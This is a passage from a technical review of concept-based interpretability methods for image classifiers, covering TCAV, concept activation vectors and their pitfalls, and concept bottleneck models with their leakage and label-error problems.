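Suppose a channel's regions cover 10,000 pixels in total, the label "lamp" covers 20,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 27,000 pixels, so the match is 3,000/27,000, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if its best match exceeds 0.04, and name it after that attribute. This standard is lenient, because an overlap of about 8% is enough when the channel's regions and the label have the same total area. A different cut-off changes the number of detectors, but they found that the ranking of networks stayed stable.

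People checked the names by looking at 15 highlighted patches per channel from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers respond to, so a channel there can respond to something recognisable and still get a poor name.

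Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels are easier to interpret than other directions in the activation space, which are weighted mixtures of channels. Earlier research had suggested that random mixtures were just as easy to interpret. The test rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which turned its 256 channels into 256 random mixtures. The next layer can undo this rotation exactly, so the network can still classify equally well. The number of different attributes with a detector fell by 80%, which shows that training had aligned some attributes with single channels.

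Bau and colleagues acknowledge that other attributes may correspond to a combination of several channels. Their method would miss these attributes, and it doesn't measure whether a channel affects the output. For example, a scene classifier could have a channel that detects lamps accurately but makes no difference to its logit for "bedroom".

### From example images to a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, addressed both problems with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They looked for a direction that can combine any number of channels, then measured how the logit changes along it. Each attribute requires only example images, with no outlines.

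In the zebra and stripes example, we run photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network and record the activations at one layer. For a convolutional layer, we put each image's values for every channel at every position in one long list. At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, this list has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers.

We then train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped images from those of the random ones. The classifier learns a flat boundary in the activation space. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

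The accuracy of the linear classifier on new images shows whether the layer's activations distinguish striped images from others. Kim and colleagues found high accuracy for colours throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. But information can be present in a layer without affecting the output. To measure the effect on the logit of class $k$, they use the directional derivative

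$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation of image $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network from that layer to the logit, and $v_C^l$ is the CAV for attribute $C$, scaled to length 1. If the layer had only two numbers, a gradient of (3, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) would give 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. Moving the activation by 0.01 towards "striped" would then raise the logit by about 0.01.

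This is the plain gradient taken along a direction in the activation space instead of for each pixel. Like the pixel gradient, it can be close to zero where the output is flat, even for an attribute that was decisive.

### What the TCAV score counts

The derivative is a local explanation. To get a global one, Kim and colleagues take all images $X_k$ of the class and compute the share with a positive derivative:

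$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images in }X_k\text{ with }S_{C,k,l}(x)>0}{\text{number of images in }X_k}$$

A score near 1 means that moving towards the attribute raises the logit for almost every image of the class, and a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none. A score around 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

The score uses only the sign of each derivative. Suppose nine of ten zebra photographs have a derivative of +0.01 and one has a derivative of −5. The score is 0.9, which looks like strong evidence that stripes matter. But the mean derivative is (9 × 0.01 − 5)/10 = −0.491, so moving all ten activations slightly towards "striped" would lower the average logit. For the same reason, two attributes that both score 1 may differ greatly in their effect. Kim and colleagues note that a measure based on magnitudes could replace the share of positive signs.

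Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that the score gives hardly any information at some layers. Only averaging and a weighted sum follow the last grid of ResNet-50, so the gradient of a class's logit there is the same for every image. Each CAV therefore has the same derivative for every image in the class, and its score is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers.

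Any set of images yields a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time. They discard the attribute unless a two-sided t-test shows that its mean score differs from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet, a 2014 convolutional network. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of CAVs trained to separate one set of random images from another, because the score expected by chance is often close to 0.5 but may not equal it.

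An attribute can pass the test even if its effect is small. If 500 runs have a mean score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean lies about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. The result is highly significant, although the logit rises for barely more than half of the images.

### Captions in photographs and lesions in the retina

Many results for standard ImageNet networks were as expected. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. With only 30 images per attribute, "arms" ranked as more important for dumbbells than the alternatives, which agreed with earlier generated pictures of dumbbells with an arm attached. The attribute "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", a bias that nobody had labelled in the training data. These results are plausible, but a method could produce such results without measuring the network correctly.

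Kim and colleagues therefore set up a test in which they knew roughly what the network used. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each picture. They trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of having a random word instead of the correct one. A network could learn to classify by the photograph, the caption or both.

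To find out whether the networks relied on the image or the caption, they tested them on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the caption should do badly on these. For each class, they then made one CAV from the images and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and compared the CAVs' scores with the networks' accuracy on the photographs without captions.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the score for the image were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose as noise made the caption a less reliable clue. People learned almost nothing from heatmaps of the same networks about which of the two attributes mattered more.

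This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a shift from one attribute to another, but the standard it is compared with is only approximate. A network that had learned to use either the caption or the photograph would also do well without captions, so high accuracy proves that the photograph is sufficient but not that the network ignores the caption. The two attributes were also very different, which makes their CAVs easier to separate than those of, say, two kinds of lesion.

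Kim and colleagues tested kinds of lesion in a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0, no disease, to 4, the most advanced form. For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use to diagnose it and low for a sign that they don't. For level 1, the model differed from the doctor they consulted, in that a type of aneurysm typical of level 2 had a fairly high score. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and the doctor said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

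The score is consistent with the error, but the explanation is incomplete. A positive derivative for level 1 means more of these aneurysms would raise the level 1 logit, which by itself would make the correct grade more likely. For the aneurysms to cause the error, they would have to raise the level 2 logit even more. Nobody changed the model or the images to test whether they do.

### Different layers, different answers

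Nicolson and colleagues studied three properties of CAVs that can make a score misleading even if it passes the significance test. They ran most of their experiments on Elements, a dataset they generated. Each image contains four shapes that vary in colour and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", so the true relation between attributes and classes is known. Their small convolutional network classified the images almost perfectly.

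CAVs for the same attribute in different layers are not equivalent. If they were, adding the earlier layer's CAV to its activations would change the later layer's activations by exactly the later layer's CAV, for every image. A single ReLU is enough to prevent this. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no fixed vector in the next layer matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact equivalence requires the layers in between to compute a linear function, plus at most a periodic function whose period is exactly the earlier layer's CAV. A real network is very unlikely to meet this condition.

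They then measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50. The CAVs of two layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but some mismatch remained even after they optimised the later layer's CAV to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

The scores can differ enough between layers to reverse a conclusion. In the Elements network, the attribute "cross" appeared to influence a class positively at one layer and negatively at the next, although the linear classifiers at both layers were more than 93% accurate. In the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to support "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, while the scores at earlier layers indicated no sensitivity to stripes.

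Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score to measure how often layers disagree. It is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the chance level, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 6 ImageNet classes and 16 attributes. Layers split evenly in only 5.5% of Elements cases and 2.1% of ImageNet cases, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or lower. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. This exposes contradictions but doesn't resolve them, because each layer may represent a different aspect of the attribute and there is no rule for choosing between them.

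### Related attributes and position

A CAV can also represent attributes besides the one it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and demonstrated it by training networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all combinations of colour and shape were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles and no other shapes were red. They measured the similarity of the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two CAVs showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as CAVs computed repeatedly for the same attribute.

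Even the small association affected the scores. For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on all combinations had high scores only for "striped" and "triangle". The network trained on images in which only triangles could be red also had a high score for "red". It made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it probably didn't use colour and that the score for "red" was misleading.

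That conclusion goes slightly further than the evidence. Perfect accuracy shows that the network can recognise a striped triangle without red, but red could still raise the logit. Red would even be valid evidence in this version of the data, since every red shape is a triangle. Recolouring a blue striped triangle red and comparing the two logits would be a more direct test.

Mutually exclusive attributes were also linked. The CAV for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so moving along it made the activations both more red and less blue. Nicolson and colleagues advise computing the similarity between every pair of CAVs in a study and checking that the results fit what is known about the attributes. This check can reveal entangled attributes but doesn't separate them.

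Finally, a convolutional layer's CAV can depend on position. It has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. To detect this, we can arrange the weights back into the layer's grid and compute the length of the vector in each cell. Cells where the length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the derivative.

When the probe images had stripes in random places, these lengths were even across the grid on average, but when the stripes were always on the left, the lengths were larger there. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of those for the right often did not differ from chance. Probe images that all show an attribute in the same place can therefore mislead a researcher, but they can also be used to test whether a network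 treats the two sides of an image differently.

### A plausible result for melanoma

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They tested 12 clinical attributes that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular streaks. They also tested dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture as possible shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

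The linear classifiers for the clinical attributes were only 50–65% accurate (chance is 50%) when the negative examples were random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the attribute. The resulting scores looked convincing because many agreed across layers, and irregular features tended to support the malignant class, as a doctor would expect.

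The similarity check undermined this result. CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. "Regular vascular structures", for example, had a similarity of zero or less with every attribute except "irregular vascular structures". The two CAVs used the same negative images, which showed no vascular structures, so both may mostly have represented the presence of such structures. With random negative images this pattern disappeared, but the classifiers were close to chance. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could be interpreted.

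The shortcuts were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80–90%. The CAV for dark borders put most of its weight at the top of the image, so the researchers flipped the probe images at random. This raised its accuracy and made the scores significant at more layers, although the weights remained uneven. The evidence that dark corners affected the model was weak. The ruler had a positive influence on the prediction of malignancy according to the score at one layer and a negative influence according to the score at another, and the accuracies of the two layers' classifiers differed by less than one percentage point.

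### Changing the probe images

The melanoma study changed only the negative images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) changed the whole probe dataset and kept the model fixed. The model was a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal, both part of Broden.

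With Network Dissection, 60 of 123 channels received very different names from the two datasets. One was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. CAVs also changed with the dataset. The table shows five of the 32 attributes compared. AUC is the percentage of cases in which the linear classifier ranks an image with the attribute above one without it, so 50 is chance.

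| Attribute | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 96.6 | 93.0 |
| Box | 0.086 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 89.0 | 79.3 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| Rock | −0.024 | 92.6 | 82.8 |

The average similarity over all 32 attributes was below 0.1. Both directions for "rock" separated their own images well, but they were barely similar to each other. A CAV can therefore be accurate on held-out probe images without representing the attribute in other photographs.

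Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a simple rule that predicts the model's output from the labels of the attributes in each image. For "hockey arena", the most important attributes were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets do. For example, 12% of Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k images, and "dog" appeared in the explanation of "corn field" only with Pascal. They recommend choosing probe images that resemble the model's training data, which is often hard because few large datasets have attribute labels.

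### Attributes that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "the model predicts bathroom because of the toilet" assumes that the model can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers for the Broden attributes on the activations of a ResNet-18. They compared how well these classifiers detected attributes with how well the scene model predicted its classes. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images that contain the attribute above the rest, and adjusted it to make rare and common attributes comparable.

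The median was 7.6% for attributes and 37.5% for scenes. The gap was larger for a dataset of birds, at 2.3% for attributes such as plumage and 65.9% for species. An existing method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by five attributes that were all harder to learn than the class itself: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

The amount of data is probably part of the reason. A Broden object label has 491 images on average, while one of the standard scene datasets has 2.4 million images for 205 classes. Many attributes also occupy a small part of the picture, whereas a scene fills all of it. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the scene model had a whole network trained for its classes, while the attributes had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. However, using activations from a network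 trained on scenes made no significant difference.

The result doesn't show that the model ignores toilets. A model might respond to white porcelain or tiled walls, which often appear with a toilet, and a method restricted to Broden's labels would then report "toilet" as the nearest available attribute. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only attributes that are easier to learn than the class. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

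### How many attributes people can follow

People also have trouble with long lists of attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online and showed them scene photographs with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 attributes. Participants marked which attributes were present, and a program used their answers to calculate which of four scene classes the explanation favoured. Another group instead saw example images for each class and guessed the model's prediction.

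| Explanation | Median time per image | Attributes present that people recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The researchers chose photographs for which the correct labels always led to the model's prediction, so perfect recognition would have given 100% in the last column. The whole shortfall therefore comes from participants' mistakes in recognising attributes, which removed nearly all of the advantage over example images.

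When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attributes, and saw how often each was correct, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues take 32 as the upper limit. The evidence for that exact number is weak, because recognition had already become worse between 8 and 16 attributes and only 21% of participants preferred 32. But the existing methods the researchers examined used between 112 and 1,197 attributes, far more than anyone could check by hand.

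### Making the scores more stable

Much of the recent work on CAVs concerns the narrower problem of how the random images affect the result. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note that TCAV may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, even with the same model and attribute images. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments on images, text and tables were consistent with this, as were those with CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two models that combine images and text.

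The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often fell at first and then stayed level however many random images Wenkmann and Garreau added. Some images of the class have a derivative at or near zero, so a slight change in the CAV is enough to flip its sign. If the true derivative is exactly zero, the estimate is positive about half the time, no matter how small the error is. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using all the random images for one CAV to get a stable direction, but dividing them among several CAVs and averaging the scores to get a stable score.

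They also recommend replacing the linear classifier with a simpler calculation, the mean activation of the attribute images minus that of the random images. This gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time. Two methods from 2025, Pattern-CAV and FastCAV, use almost the same idea. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the images instead of the random ones. This changes only the length of the vector, so both methods give the same direction and the same TCAV score. The developers of FastCAV reported an average speed-up of about 46 times. None of these methods prevents entanglement or corrects for badly chosen probe images. For example, a CAV's direction can still mix red with triangles.

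Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to divide the images. In *α-TCAV*, they replace the abrupt change at zero with a smooth curve. For each image they estimate $\tau_i$, the standard deviation of the derivative $S_i$ that results from the choice of probe images, and compute

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of images in the class and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets how steep the curve is. With $\kappa = 1$ and no prior preference for either sign, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive. A very large $\kappa$ gives back the original score.

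Their formulas allow a comparison for a single image, assuming normally distributed errors. The table gives the expected score and then its variance, for a true derivative of zero and for one two standard deviations above zero when a single CAV uses all the probe images.

| Score | Derivative of zero | Two standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, one CAV | 0.50 (0.250) | 0.98 (0.022) |
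| Sign, average of four CAVs | 0.50 (0.063) | 0.84 (0.033) |
| Smooth curve with κ = 1, one CAV | 0.50 (0.083) | 0.92 (0.017) |

Dividing the images helps a lot in the neutral case, the one that worried Wenkmann and Garreau. In the clearer case it makes the score less decisive and more variable, because each of the four CAVs is computed from only a quarter of the images. The smooth score is a reasonable compromise and needs only one CAV, but it depends on a good estimate of $\tau_i$.

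The smooth score only partly restores the magnitudes that the original score discards. In the example of the ten zebras, nine have a derivative of +0.01 and one has a derivative of −5. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for each, the nine small values are barely distinguishable from zero, and the smooth score is 0.49 instead of the original 0.9. With enough probe images to reduce the standard deviation to 0.001, the nine signs become nearly certain and the smooth score returns to 0.9, although the mean derivative is still −0.491. The smooth score measures confidence in the direction of an effect, so reporting the effect's size requires the derivatives themselves.

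## What changes when a model is built to decide through attributes?

Even if stripes have a high TCAV score for "zebra", the network may not need them, because it also computes the logit from everything else in the activations. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a list of attributes from the image and then computes the class from those predictions alone.

### From attributes to a class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the paper that gave these models their name, writes the prediction as

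$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $g$ is a deep network that turns the image $x$ into $k$ attribute scores, and $f$ predicts the outcome from the scores. In one of the paper's examples, attributes such as bone spurs predict the severity of arthritis. For classification, $f$ is usually a single linear layer, so the logit of class $j$ is

$$S_j = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{ji}\,\hat{c}_i$$

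Such a model might label a photograph of a living room as "bedroom" because it wrongly detects a bed. The scores below come from an example in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), and the weights are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Score | Weight for "living room" | Weight for "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
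| Bed | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |

With no constant terms, the logit for "living room" is 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.6, and the logit for "bedroom" is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A user who sees no bed in the photograph can set the bed score to 0. The logit for "living room" then rises to 1.4 and the logit for "bedroom" falls to 0.8, so the prediction changes to "living room" without retraining.

We can turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to $k$ numbers and training each number to match the label of one attribute. Independent training trains $f$ on the correct attributes, without exposing it to $g$'s mistakes. Sequential training trains $g$ first, then trains $f$ on $g$'s predictions. Joint training trains both at once, with a constant that balances attribute errors against outcome errors. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that all three methods had errors on the final task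 comparable to those of standard networks.

This design assumes that the attributes capture everything in the image that helps predict the class. Knab and colleagues point out that when attributes are missing, either the model loses information and becomes less accurate, or the information gets through the attribute scores in some other form.

### Keeping a map for each attribute

The model above gives each attribute one score for the whole image, so it doesn't show where it detected the bed. Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019), in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, had already built a bottleneck, SIAM, that keeps a map for each attribute. It predicts how scenic people would find a landscape. The scenicness scores came from volunteers who rated 200,000 outdoor photographs of the UK, and the 33 attributes came from a separate collection of labelled photographs.

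The attribute labels only list what each photograph contains. SIAM therefore learns its maps by averaging each one over the image and comparing the average with the label. To compute the scenic score, it multiplies each attribute map $A_i$ by a learned template $T_i$, a grid of weights with one value for each position $p$:

$$y = b + \sum_i w_i \sum_p T_i(p)\,A_i(p)$$

The templates weight each attribute according to where it appears in the picture. The farming template had positive weights in the lower half and negative weights in the top third. Ocean, snow and rugged terrain raised the score almost everywhere, while metal, glass and wires lowered it.

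Restricting the model to 33 attributes reduced its accuracy only slightly. SIAM's typical error was 1.01, compared with 0.987 for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Marcos and colleagues labelled 90 of the landscape photographs by hand and found that SIAM detected the attributes about as well as four annotators agreed with each other.

The maps made some of SIAM's mistakes easy to find. In one photograph, SIAM classified a reflection in water as road, which lowered the score, and in another it classified a reflection on a lake as ice, which raised the score. Other mistakes came from attributes missing from its list. The unrestricted network picked up the charm of a vintage tram and a pleasant boat, but SIAM had only general attributes such as "metal" and "transport" for them. Marcos and colleagues describe the model as blind to contributions from outside its list. Every map can be correct in such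 a case, so inspecting the maps wouldn't reveal what is missing.

A much longer list reduces this problem. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, used a language model to list features of each class, which gave 4,741 attributes for ImageNet. To locate each attribute, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They drew a red circle at each position of a 7 by 7 grid, one at a time, and recorded CLIP's score for every attribute. They then trained a single layer on top of an existing network to reproduce the resulting score maps. Their model pools each map into one score and passes the scores to a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero.

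A user can edit a map by adding a constant to it within a chosen region. In one example, the model labelled a traffic light as a parking meter, and its maps showed that it had detected street signs where the lights were. Benou and Riklin Raviv added 1 to the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region, and the model then chose the correct class.

The edit shows that the final layer would have given the right answer with different attribute scores, but it doesn't explain why the network scored the lights as signs. A still photograph can't show the ability to change colour, so a user can't tell from the picture whether the original score was wrong. The position of the edit may also matter less than it seems. If the model pools by averaging, raising 5 of the 49 cells by 1 adds 5/49, or about 0.10, to the attribute's score wherever those cells are, but SIAM's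 templates make the position matter.

### Attributes that nobody named

Another way to avoid an incomplete list is to let training determine the attributes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, did this with a model called BotCL. Its user chooses only the number of attributes. For each one, the network learns a pattern to look for and produces a map of where it finds it. The attribute's score is

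$$t_i = \tanh\Big(\sum_p a_i(p)\Big)$$

where $a_i(p)$ is the map's value at position $p$, and a linear layer computes the class from these scores. Since there are no attribute labels, additional training objectives have to make the attributes meaningful. They reward similar scores for images of the same class, consistent appearance within an attribute and differences between attributes.

With 50 attributes, BotCL classified 200 bird species with 74.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network. It also did slightly better on the first 200 ImageNet classes, but its accuracy fell when there were more classes. People found a consistent visual element in the bird attributes in 87% of their responses, compared with 95% for regions researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles.

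These responses show that people could describe the attributes, but not that each attribute covered only one thing. Wang and colleagues tested this with generated images in which five shapes determined the class. BotCL classified the images almost perfectly, but a single attribute often covered several shapes. A name based on a few example images could therefore be too narrow.

BotCL learns its attributes together with the classification task. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a trained network and uses an algorithm to find directions in its activations. The method scores each direction by its cosine similarity to the image's activation, keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A sparse linear layer then computes the class from the remaining scores.

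The selection matters because sparse weights alone don't make an explanation short. Each class may depend on only a few attributes, but those attributes differ from class to class. In Label-free CBM, an earlier method, an average of 4,238 attributes affected the logits for a single ImageNet photograph. Schrodi and colleagues reduced this to 42 out of 3,000, which is still more than the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed for human readers. *AnyBottle* (2026) varies the number of attributes according to the model's confidence.

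### Is the explanation true by construction?

In a linear bottleneck, the attributes' contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the logit, so we can be certain that the number labelled "bed" added 0.8 to the logit for "bedroom" in the example above. However, the design does not guarantee that this number measures the presence of a bed.

One reason for doubt is leakage, in which the attribute scores carry information that isn't part of the attributes' meaning. BotCL's scores are supposed to show whether an attribute is present, but their formula also makes them depend on its area. A map that sums to 0.5 gives a score of 0.46, while one that sums to 1.5 gives 0.91. When Wang and colleagues pushed the scores harder towards 0 or 1, accuracy fell, and they suggest that the model had been using this information.

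Joint training can also cause leakage. When Marcos and colleagues trained SIAM's attribute maps only on attribute labels, its typical error on the scenic scores was 1.24. Training on both the labels and the scenic scores reduced the error to 1.01. The maps also became better at detecting the attributes, which explains some of the improvement. They may also have begun to carry information about scenery that the attribute names don't mention, but these results can't separate the two effects.

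In the extreme case, the attributes can be meaningless and the model still accurate. Suppose an image's activation consists of two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the original network computes a logit of $3a_1 - a_2$. We create two "attributes" and name them arbitrarily:

$$\text{beak} = a_1 + a_2, \qquad \text{wing} = a_1 - a_2$$

A linear layer with weights of 1 for "beak" and 2 for "wing" gives $(a_1 + a_2) + 2(a_1 - a_2) = 3a_1 - a_2$, which is the original logit. The explanation would attribute the logit to the beak and the wing, although neither score has anything to do with birds.

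Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that this works for larger networks too. If the activations lie in an $m$-dimensional linear subspace, $m$ random directions are almost certainly enough to recover them exactly, even when each activation has many more than $m$ numbers. On photographs of birds and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with meaningful attributes were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size. High accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the attribute names are right.

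An attribute score can also be correct even though the network computed it from a part of the image that doesn't show the attribute. SIAM's maps did not always match the photograph's content, which Marcos and colleagues put down to training without outlines. The red circles in *Show and Tell* leave the rest of the picture visible, so CLIP's score for one position may partly reflect something elsewhere, and the bottleneck learns to copy that score. We can test for this by removing the object and checking whether the score falls. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a photograph of a chain saw, the score for the saw-blade attribute fell by about half. This is good evidence for that attribute in that photograph, but the test has to be repeated for others.

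### Errors in generated labels

Most recent bottlenecks are post-hoc, meaning they keep a trained network fixed and add an attribute layer and a new classifier on top. The attribute layer needs labels, which come either from a separate dataset such as Broden or from a vision-language model that labels the task's own images. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied when such labels produce a faithful attribute layer, which they define as one that predicts the true attributes of the task's images as well as possible.

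Let $c$ be the true label of an attribute, $\tilde{c}$ the generated label, $\hat{c}$ the layer's prediction and $a_j$ one of the numbers in the activation. For a linear layer with a standard loss, the best weights for the true labels are those for which the average of $(\hat{c} - c)\,a_j$ is zero for every $j$. We can split this average into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{c}-c)\,a_j] = \mathbb{E}[(\hat{c}-\tilde{c})\,a_j] + \mathbb{E}[(\tilde{c}-c)\,a_j]$$

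Training on the generated labels makes the first part zero, so the layer is faithful only if the second part is also zero. This happens when the labels are correct or their errors are unrelated to the activations. Scattered mistakes can average out, but if a vision-language model assigns the label "boat" wherever there is water, the errors correlate with the activations for water, and the layer learns to give water a high score for "boat".

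To measure the consequences, they used Elements, the generated shapes from Nicolson and colleagues' study, because the true attributes are known. The task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. The table shows how often the attribute layer was right and how accurate two classifiers were when using its scores. The first classifier is trained on the scores, and the second applies the correct rule from attributes to classes, such as "red, striped and square". The second therefore works only if each score measures the attribute it is named after.

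| Source of attribute labels | Attribute accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

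The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal any of the failures. Random errors did little harm, since the correct label remained the more likely one. The labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, were the most misleading. It often missed attributes that were present. Each object has only a few of the possible attributes, so a layer that mostly predicts "absent" can be right 85% of the time and still be useless for identifying the object.

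Errors from all three models correlated with the activations, both on Elements and for the 50 bird attributes that Schmalwasser and colleagues checked. They propose ranking sources of labels by their average correlation. On Elements it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. This would make Grounding DINO the best choice, although it did worst under the correct rule. The differences are small, and the correlation doesn't measure how many errors there are, so it isn't a safe guide by itself.

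Plain shapes on a white background also differ from the photographs these models were trained on, so the failures in the table may be more severe than usual. The results for birds show that systematic errors occur in photographs too, but they don't show how much those errors would distort an explanation.

The second row of the table concerns a different problem, probe images that are unlike the task's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a more useful check here, and it needs no attribute labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets of images by their activations. The more easily the classifier separated them, the more the attribute layer's accuracy fell on the new images, with a correlation above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 between Broden and the bird photographs.

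Correct attributes don't prevent leakage either. The layer in the first row made no mistakes, yet it passed on extra information that the trained classifier used. A classifier that applies a fixed rule to the attributes can't use that information, but someone has to know the rule to build one.

### Which model does a bottleneck explain?

Building a bottleneck into a model has advantages over explaining an existing model. It gives each attribute's exact contribution instead of an estimate from gradients, and a user can correct an attribute and see the new prediction. Knab and colleagues note that it also helps locate errors. A wrong prediction of "bedroom" may come from detecting a bed that isn't there or from giving the wrong weight to correctly detected attributes. CAVs don't separate these two causes, because they leave the network unchanged.

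These advantages apply to the bottleneck model itself. A post-hoc bottleneck shares most of its layers with the original network, but its final classifier is new. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), an earlier version of Schrodi and colleagues' work that used a different selection rule, the bottleneck was 79.03% accurate on ImageNet and the original network 80.9%. The two must have disagreed on at least 1.8% of the photographs, and probably more. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that they decide in the same way, since two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different images, or give the same answers for different reasons.

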